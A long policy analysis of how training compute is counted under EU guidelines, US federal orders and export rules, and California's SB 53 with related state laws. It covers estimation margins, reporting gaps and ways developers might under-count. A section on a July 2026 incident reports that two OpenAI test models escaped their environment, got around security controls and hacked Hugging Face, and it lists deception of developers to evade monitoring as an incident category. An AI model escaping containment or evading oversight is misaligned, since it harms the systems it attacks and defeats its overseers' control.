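Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at different precisions. The rule keeps developers from declaring less compute because they trained at low precision, but they still have to use the peak speed for the format they trained in. If the 4,000 H100s trained in 8-bit at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak, which is about twice the 16-bit peak, they executed about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Applying the 40 per cent to the 16-bit peak would understate this as 9.6 × 10^24.

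Extremely low precision is harder to deal with. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Based on its energy use, they suggest the multiplier in the formula could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16. The 90-billion-parameter model would then have taken 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train instead of 8.1 × 10^24. But lower energy use doesn't mean fewer operations, and the discount is hard to reconcile with their advice to count all operations equally. The Commission's guidelines contain no such discount, and they leave open whether operations on single bits count as floating-point operations.

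### The 30 per cent margin

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a provider reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value can therefore be as high as 1.3 × 9.9 × 10^24, or about 1.29 × 10^25. Because the margin is a percentage of the estimate, the estimate can be up to 23 per cent below the true value.

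The Commission introduced the margin because compute can be difficult to estimate precisely, especially before training is complete. Even afterwards, chip drivers, software optimisations and differences between instruction sets can affect the count, according to Erben and colleagues, who suggested that regulators allow some margin of error. The margin is rather tight compared with their finding that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the lower figure is within the margin if the true value is halfway between them, but not if the higher figure is right.

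Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here would be about 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission requires only one method and lets the provider choose it, so a developer could calculate both estimates and report only the lower one. Whether this is acceptable depends on why the developer preferred that figure. Having good data on tokens but poor data on utilisation, for example, would be a sound reason to trust the design-based estimate.

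The words "best judgement" are the main safeguard against abuse. The margin covers uncertainty, so a provider cannot use it to subtract from a number it already knows. If its engineers have measured 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP, it cannot report 9.9 × 10^24 on the grounds that the difference is within 30 per cent. The margin also applies to the estimate as a whole rather than to each input. A provider that set both its utilisation and its chip-hours 20 per cent too low would report 64 per cent of the true figure. The true figure would then be 56 per cent above the estimate, which is outside the margin.

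The mistake in the worked example is also too large for the 30 per cent margin to cover. Adding 30 per cent to 9.3 × 10^24 gives 1.21 × 10^25, well below the correct total of 1.41 × 10^25. A small omission, such as a fine-tuning stage that took 1 per cent of the compute, would be within the margin. Leaving it out deliberately would still be wrong, because the guidelines expressly include all compute that contributes to parameter updates.

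As a second safeguard, the European Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. An official can then ask, for example, why a company assumed 38 per cent utilisation when its previous run achieved 46 per cent.

Both safeguards have limits. It is difficult to prove that a company did not believe its own estimate, particularly if it recorded only the assumptions that support that estimate. A series of estimates would be stronger evidence. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the true value, so a company whose forecasts were always too low, and always just under 10^25, would find it harder to defend them as its best judgement.

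The margin probably doesn't move the threshold. Under the Act, the presumption depends on the compute actually used, and the non-binding guidelines cannot change that. A model trained with 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP therefore appears to be in the upper tier even if its provider had good reason to estimate 9.9 × 10^24. The margin helps explain why the provider did not notify the Commission earlier, but the provider loses that excuse once it learns the true figure.

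### Where a count can come out too low

The examples above suggest five places where a figure can be too low. In the table, "permitted" means the guidelines allow the provider to leave the compute out or use the lower figure, "doubtful" means they do not settle whether it may do so, and "false" means the figure is lower than the guidelines require. A false figure may be an honest mistake.

| Reason for the low figure | Permitted | Doubtful | False |
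|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted stages | Leaving out evaluations, recomputed activations or the generation of public data | Leaving out the running of a reward model, or private discarded samples when the kept ones are public | Leaving out fine-tuning, or the generation of private data including discarded samples |
| Low assumed utilisation | A documented forecast from test runs or similar earlier runs | A low value with no stated reason | A value lower than the one the developer measured |
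| Compute labelled as research | Exploratory work that contributed only lessons for people | Whole batches of generated data that the developer rejected | Runs that produced parameters or private data for the final model |
| Work split between entities | Leaving out an independent company's later changes to the model | Leaving out private synthetic data from a supplier that doesn't disclose its compute | Leaving out training by a contractor on the provider's behalf |
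| Late updating | An early estimate that the developer corrects promptly | Waiting to revise the figure while plans for further training are still uncertain | Keeping the old figure after learning that the total will cross the threshold |

Companies can discuss the doubtful cases with the AI Office before they become disputes. According to CADE Project, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

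Research compute is difficult to classify because the same activity can be counted or excluded. The European Commission excludes failed experiments in generating synthetic data but includes discarded samples. Suppose the developer in the worked example generated its ten trillion tokens in five batches of two trillion each and used only the last batch. If the first four were trials of methods that didn't work, they are excluded as failed experiments, and the total is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If all five came from the same method and the developer chose the best one, the first four count as discarded samples, and the total is 1.41 × 10^25 FLOP. What the developer called the batches at the time should make no difference. An official would need to know how they differed and why the developer rejected four of them.

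Splitting the work between companies does not normally reduce the compute counted for a model. The Commission treats later development "on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model, and a company that has a model developed for it and then markets it is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. Renting chips from several cloud companies does not change the total either, although each cloud company will see only part of the run.

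When one company trains a model further using another company's service, it is less clear whether this is an independent modification, to which separate rules apply, or work done for the original provider. The European Commission decides case by case and says that control over the model's parameters may be important.

The rule on private synthetic data makes no exception for bought data, so the buyer should apparently count the compute used to generate it. But the buyer may not know which model the supplier used or how many samples it discarded. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a dataset whose creators used 17 models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their compute. They also argue that a counting rule should not treat companies that generate data themselves differently from those that buy it. The Commission's wording applies the same rule to both, but the buyer has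 to estimate a figure that a company generating its own data can look up.

If a provider is late to update its compute estimate, a figure that was accurate when pre-training began may be wrong after a long period of reinforcement learning. Besides monitoring its compute, the provider must keep the technical documentation up to date throughout the model's life, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The 30 per cent margin does not formally shrink when training ends, but by then the provider can replace many of its assumptions with measurements and would struggle to describe the original forecast as its best judgement.

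## US federal policy: the 10^26 reporting line and what followed it

The US federal government had a compute threshold before the EU did. In 2023 it told companies to report very large training runs and told owners of very large computing clusters to report their clusters, which gave officials a second figure to compare with the first. The scheme lasted a little over a year. As of December 2026, no federal measure in force appears to require developers to calculate or report their training compute.

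### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The order defined these as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. As in the EU, models with safeguards against misuse still counted.

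Companies had to report their current and planned training activities, who held the model's parameters, how they protected both, and how the model performed in red-team tests. The order set interim thresholds for which models were covered, to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. The main one was 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The EU Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer that did part of its training arithmetic in integers could argue that those steps fall outside the EU's count, an argument the American wording ruled out.

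For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. About 100 H100 chips can perform that many operations in a month at 40 per cent utilisation, which is within reach of a university or a small biotechnology company. The order did not define "primarily", so a developer that mixed in enough ordinary text to bring the biological share below half could probably have claimed the higher threshold.

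The order used training compute to determine whether a company had to report, but did not list the amount of compute among the things to report. Its phrase about training activities was broad enough for the Commerce Department to ask for that amount.

### The cluster line

The order's other threshold applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. The networking condition was there because chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so slowly connected servers are of little use for training.

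About 101,000 H100s, each with a peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, would reach 10^20 FLOP/s. The order did not say which number format to use, so an owner of 60,000 H100s would have exceeded the threshold by the chips' 8-bit peak speed but been well under it by their 16-bit peak speed.

A cluster just large enough to report under the order could reach the 10^26-operation reporting threshold for training runs in about 12 days at full speed, or about 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

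This gave officials a rough check on developers. Running such a cluster for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation would perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If a company reported the cluster and ran it for that long, but reported no training run above 10^26 operations, officials could ask how it had used the cluster. The company could have an innocent explanation, such as serving users or training several smaller models. Officials could work out the maximum training compute from the cluster's size, but they could not tell from its size how the owner had divided the work.

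The check also had a gap, because a smaller cluster can reach the same total by running for longer. A cluster at half the reporting threshold, running at 40 per cent utilisation, takes 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, and its owner would not have had to report it. Nor would a company that split its chips between two distant sites, each below the threshold. In those cases the government would have had only the developer's own count of the training compute.

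### The 2024 reporting proposal

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a one-off mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a rule that would make the reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024).

Under the draft rule, companies would have emailed BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, including any they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The rule would have covered US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS expected it to affect between zero and 15 companies, because the threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. The draft left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

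The draft clearly treated a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as the design-based formula does, even though chips usually perform both in a single step. A developer that counted each such step as one operation would use a 3 in the formula instead of a 6, which would halve the total, so it would count a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25.

The draft was much less clear about which stages of training to add together. The executive order had applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The draft instead applied to any training run above that figure. It defined a run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and expressly included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spent 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The developer would have to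 report if the two stages counted as one process, because the total was 1.1 × 10^26, but neither stage was over the threshold if they counted separately. The draft had no equivalent of the EU's rule that all the stages belong to one cumulative total.

It was even more doubtful that compute used to generate synthetic data counted, since the model generating the data isn't being trained at the time. The draft didn't mention synthetic data, set an estimation method or margin of error, or require companies to show their calculation. A developer could have left out a good deal of compute under this wording and had a stronger case for calling it lawful avoidance than under the EU's guidelines.

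BIS also changed the cluster line. It dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so a company could no longer stay below the line by spreading a fast-linked cluster over neighbouring buildings. It raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower links. It also specified that peak speed meant speed "without sparsity". Chip makers often advertise a doubled speed that applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip.

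### What would have exposed or punished a false report

The draft would have required companies to correct incomplete reports within 14 days and answer follow-up questions within seven. It had no similar step for checking whether a complete report was true.

BIS did have strong powers to investigate. The draft relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information about industries that supply national defence, including by demanding records, inspecting premises and taking sworn testimony. BIS therefore had to justify the reports on defence grounds. It argued that the armed forces would depend on AI models and that the government needed to know whether American companies could supply capable, reliable and secure ones. BIS would have kept the reports confidential, so outside researchers could not have compared the declared figures with other evidence.

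The draft regulation went further than the EU's rules in one respect. It would have required a company that had reported a large run or cluster to write to BIS in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to affirm that it had nothing new to report. An untrue affirmation would have been a false statement, while an EU developer that stays silent makes no false statement. But the requirement covered only companies that had already reported something, so a developer that hid its first large run would not have had to send any affirmations.

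The draft contained no penalty of its own, but under the Defense Production Act a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general federal statute also makes it a crime to lie knowingly to the government, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a training run that Heim and Koessler put at about $70 million in 2024. The risk of prison probably matters more, at least to the employee who signs the report. Both offences require intent, so a prosecutor would have had little hope of convicting someone who had read "training run" narrowly and could cite the wording in support.

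### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Executive Order 14110 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. The report would have had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Providers would also have had to stop supplying foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information. Further rules would have required the resellers to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they connected from. The department published its proposal in January 2024.

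The interim test for these reports was narrower than the one for American developers. A run counted only if it both took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met the 10^20 FLOP/s line. For example, 40,000 H100s rented by a foreign company would have a combined peak of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than half the cluster line, but at 40 per cent utilisation they would reach 10^26 operations in 73 days. The cloud provider would not have had to report that run under the interim test, although an American developer would have had to report the same run.

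The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised either proposal. The later section on records and audits covers cloud reporting as a way to enforce thresholds.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that he did so through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a long list of Biden's orders. Many accounts instead credit Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which came three days later. Order 14179 set the new policy, and later orders build on it, including the one in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

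The September 2024 draft had cited the revoked order as one of its legal authorities. Without the order, BIS no longer had an instruction to collect the reports.

### The 10^26 line in export law

A week before the revocation, US export law adopted the same threshold. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and recipients. It also created the first US export control on model parameters, which covered closed models (those with unpublished parameters) trained with 10^26 operations or more. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, BIS could adjust the threshold.

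A compute count had more serious consequences under this rule than under the reporting rules, because it determined whether a company needed permission, or an exception, before copying its model to a data centre abroad. The developer still did the counting. The rule also covered some foreign models produced on advanced chips subject to US controls, and fine-tuning such a model or compressing it to a lower precision did not exempt it.

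BIS also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if they helped train a model above the threshold for a company based outside a list of trusted countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. It then had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. To know whether the warning applied, the provider needed a rough idea of the customer's training compute, which it usually can't work out without the customer's help.

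Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that policy but notes that an older licence requirement for Chinese companies' overseas branches still applied.

However, the announcement did not repeal anything. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the refusal to enforce was a rule because it suspended the requirements for everyone, so the department should have submitted it to Congress first. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case. For a year and a half, a company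 that exported without permission a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could have been breaking a rule that the responsible agency had promised not to enforce.

### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS ended this situation on 19 November 2026 with an interim rule that formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model parameters. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) summarizes the main changes.

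The new rule is about renting chips. BIS had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover cloud computing, according to another law firm's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore use them in a data centre in a third country. BIS wrote in its press release (2026) that the rule is meant to keep companies from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements".

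An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

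That is a measure of capacity, like the old cluster line, but the cluster line was more than 130 times higher. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore restricts access long before a customer could train a model of the size Executive Order 14110 covered. It also adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it just by spreading a customer's chips over several sites.

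The test is how much hardware a customer can use, so an operator doesn't have to find out how many operations a training run took. The rule requires some exporters to report shipments, but it does not appear to require anyone to report training compute.

### From compute to tested abilities

The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), defines frontier models by their cyber abilities and contains no compute figure. It tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".

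Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that there will be gaps if major developers decline to take part.

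A developer gains nothing under this order by under-declaring compute. It could gain by making a model look weak at hacking, although that is harder to do precisely because the tests are secret. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that doesn't want the government to look at its model can more easily decline to take part.

The administration has not always relied on voluntary cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. It was responding to what the model could do and did not need to consider how much compute was used to train it.

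### Proposals for a federal law

Any new duty to report compute would now probably have to come from Congress. The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft that has not been formally introduced. The Congressional Research Service lists transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models among the draft's subjects. For three years after passage, it would also override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Depending on the final wording, that could suspend the states' compute thresholds. If it did, and Congress set no threshold of its own, American developers would have no domestic compute threshold to report against.

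Anthropic has been pressing for federal safety legislation, and its proposal reportedly sets the threshold for large developers at 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked that figure on 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold 100 times lower would also cover developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that compliance has a fixed cost, which a rich laboratory can absorb more easily than a small competitor, so rules aimed at the most advanced models could end up protecting the companies that build them.

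Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer a large amount of training compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of that size would cost $7 million. If the cost of computing has kept halving every two years or so, the same run would now cost closer to $3 million, which many start-ups can afford.

A law can exempt small companies by size, whatever its compute threshold. If the 10^25 line applied only to developers with large revenues or research budgets, it would not cover a start-up with one $3 million training run. How far this answers the objection depends on how the law defines a large developer, and whether it includes medium-sized companies that compete with the leading laboratories.

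Supporters of a lower line can also argue that 10^26 misses too much, because better algorithms, post-training and distillation can improve a model. Anthropic's disclosure about its own training runs, described in the next section, suggests that powerful models can stay below 10^26. If the threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, including some harmless models does little damage. Sacks's concern about fixed costs applies most to a law that imposes all the duties on everyone above the line. Companies that sell their models in the EU already have to compare their compute with 10^25, so the counting itself would add little work for them.

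A lower line would also change who has a reason to declare a false figure. A developer that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP would have to report less than a tenth of the true amount to get below 10^26, and less than a hundredth to get below 10^25. Misstating utilisation would not be enough for either, and the second false figure would be far more obvious. The developers close to a 10^25 line would be smaller companies with weaker models. Avoiding the cost of compliance would save them more relative to their size, but an undetected false declaration would put the public at less risk.

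## California's SB 53: powerful models below 10^26

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as in Executive Order 14110, and it has been the main compute threshold in force in the United States since January 2026. Each developer works out privately whether its model is above the threshold, and SB 53 does not require it to report the compute figure or tell the state its conclusion.

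### Two tests

The law's first test is training compute. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Foundation models are trained on broad data, produce general output and can be adapted to many tasks, so a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins would be outside the law at any size. The compute count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute.

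Under the second test, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have duties in addition to those that apply to every frontier developer.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses | Publish summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played |
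| Safety plan | – | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
| Incidents | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt | – |
| Internal use | – | Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make no such statement about following the framework |
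| Staff | Don't silence or punish employees who report certain dangers or violations | Give those employees an anonymous internal channel |

Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations therefore has all the duties in the middle column but faces no civil penalty under the law for neglecting them.

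Most of these duties apply to particular models. A company with one model above 10^26 and five below it has to publish a release report and report critical incidents only for the one above. Under the law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving their smaller models.

### What the count leaves open

SB 53 has a single sentence on counting compute, while the EU guidelines have an annex. That sentence gives no estimation method or margin of error and does not mention synthetic data.

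Suppose a developer uses 6.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. If a quarter of the reinforcement learning operations go to generating answers and the developer leaves those out, the total falls to 9.5 × 10^25. Leaving them out would probably be wrong, because the law counts "computing" for reinforcement learning and the method doesn't work without the answers.

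The compute used to generate synthetic data for pre-training is harder to fit into SB 53's wording, because the developer generates the data before the training run starts. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data would have to declare 1.1 × 10^26 in the EU, but could reasonably conclude that it was below California's 10^26 threshold.

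The wording also has a gap when two companies share the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it seems to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10^26. Read literally, the law would cover the model but neither company that made it. Two subsidiaries of one group could try this argument too, since the law adds up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. A court might well reject the argument, because courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

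### Silence instead of a false figure

The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services describes the state's portal for submitting reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use. The law does not require developers to include training compute in either, or in the release reports they publish.

In California, a developer could hide a large training run by not publishing the required documents, without having to declare a false number. The Attorney General could sue a large developer for this, but would have to prove that training the model took more than 10^26 operations.

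If the developer did publish a false figure, the ban on false statements might not apply. The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk, the management of that risk and, for large developers, compliance with the framework. The Attorney General would have to argue that "we used 8 × 10^25 operations" was a statement about one of those. The ban also exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect many honest mistakes in counting.

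Outsiders can sometimes tell when a developer hasn't published a document it promised. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments and had not done so for its latest models. The group could compare OpenAI's public commitment with its website, but it would have had no public record against which to check a claim that a model was below 10^26.

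Specialists disagree about which models exceed the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. The gap can't be that large, since Llama 3.1 405B had already used about 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024, within a factor of three of the threshold. But Carnegie's account also relies on estimates, made without the developers' records.

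### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have modeled laws on SB 53, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits of large developers from 2028.

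New York has also opened registration for large frontier developers. This should help when companies don't say whether they are covered, because officials will have a list of those that consider themselves covered and can ask a leading company why it isn't on it. Officials would still need evidence to dispute the company's answer.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power. The EU can designate a model below its threshold. California has no such power and no duties for compute suppliers, so the developer's own count of training compute matters more there than in the EU.

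### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A lawyer quoted by Newsweek describes hundreds of AI agents coordinating to get around security controls. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

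The word "threshold" is confusing here, because SB 53 has one threshold for models and another for incidents. The incident threshold is the likelier reason. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
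- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The hack of Hugging Face does not appear to have hurt anyone or done damage on that scale, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. It requires no injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Someone would also have to judge whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely escaped, and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe.

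This may be why officials have described the case differently. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in its official summary of a bill to amend SB 53, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), calls it "unclear" whether this or any other incident of the past year met the reporting threshold.

Another explanation is that SB 53 does not apply to models still in training or testing. The text only partly supports this. Incident reports must state whether the incident was associated with internal use, so a developer can't avoid reporting just because it has not released the model. However, the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model halfway through a 1.5 × 10^26 run has used 7.5 × 10^25 and may not be a frontier model yet, even though its developer is already a frontier developer.

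There is no sign that the state relied on the compute threshold, though it could have played a part, since OpenAI does not appear to have published compute totals for the two models. A model trained with 10^27 operations could have done the same things to Hugging Face, and the state would have faced the same questions about injury, damage and deception, so lowering the threshold alone would not have settled them.

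### The Claude models below the line

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some of these were at the frontier. A few days earlier, David Sacks had put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. If McCandlish is right, some of the most capable models of 2026 used less than a tenth of that.

On these figures, SB 53 does not treat those models as frontier models. "Most" suggests that at least one Claude model was above the threshold. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and has to maintain a framework for that model. For the others, SB 53 would not require it to publish a release report or report a critical incident. Anthropic may do both voluntarily, but SB 53 would not prevent it from stopping.

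Nothing in McCandlish's statement suggests that anyone reported less compute than the rules require, and Anthropic did not have to declare a figure to California. A developer that trains a very good model with 8 × 10^25 operations is lawfully below the threshold, and may have used less compute only because it is expensive.

Outsiders cannot check the statement, because McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not say how Anthropic had counted. Suppose a model took 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 for private synthetic data. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.2 × 10^26 with it, so a company could truthfully say that the model was above or below 10^26. To decide between the two totals, an outsider would need the number of parameters, the number of tokens at each stage and the amount of data generated.

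The European Commission may know more than California about a model's training compute. If a Claude model on the EU market used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be well above the EU threshold, and Anthropic would have to notify the Commission of its compute. Those notifications are not public. Even if California obtained them, it would have to subtract any compute that the EU counts and SB 53 does not.

### Proposals to change the law

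OpenAI was the first major laboratory to call for changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. In August 2026 it proposed that the law cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and that developers be required to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin reports that it defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. These changes would address an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the reported proposals do not lower the compute threshold. A model like the Claude models McCandlish described could therefore remain outside the law.

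In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations on outside verification, shutdown powers and incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The official announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists the report's main proposals, including independent testing at every stage, a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

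The announcement does not mention the compute threshold, but it says that the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies". If the state took that literally, it would not need a compute figure to decide which companies had to meet the standards. It would still need some way to decide which models were powerful enough for the heavier measures, unless it applied those measures to every model.

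SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and new ones are due every year after that. The department must consider how early and how easily a company can tell whether it is covered, and it should aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

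Compute does well on the first of these criteria, because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, but it does badly on the last. Revenue is much easier to verify, since companies keep accounts that auditors and tax authorities check, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a particular model is. The department can only recommend that the legislature make changes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General make some adjustments by regulation, but legislators removed this power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

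### AB 1

On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would lower the compute threshold to 10^25. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is among its sponsors. Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. SB 27, a more aggressive bill introduced the same day, also uses a 10^25 threshold.

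AB 1 would also change the size test, defining a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would cover a well-funded start-up that has no product to sell. Under SB 53, such a company can train a model far above 10^26 and never face a civil penalty, because it has no revenue.

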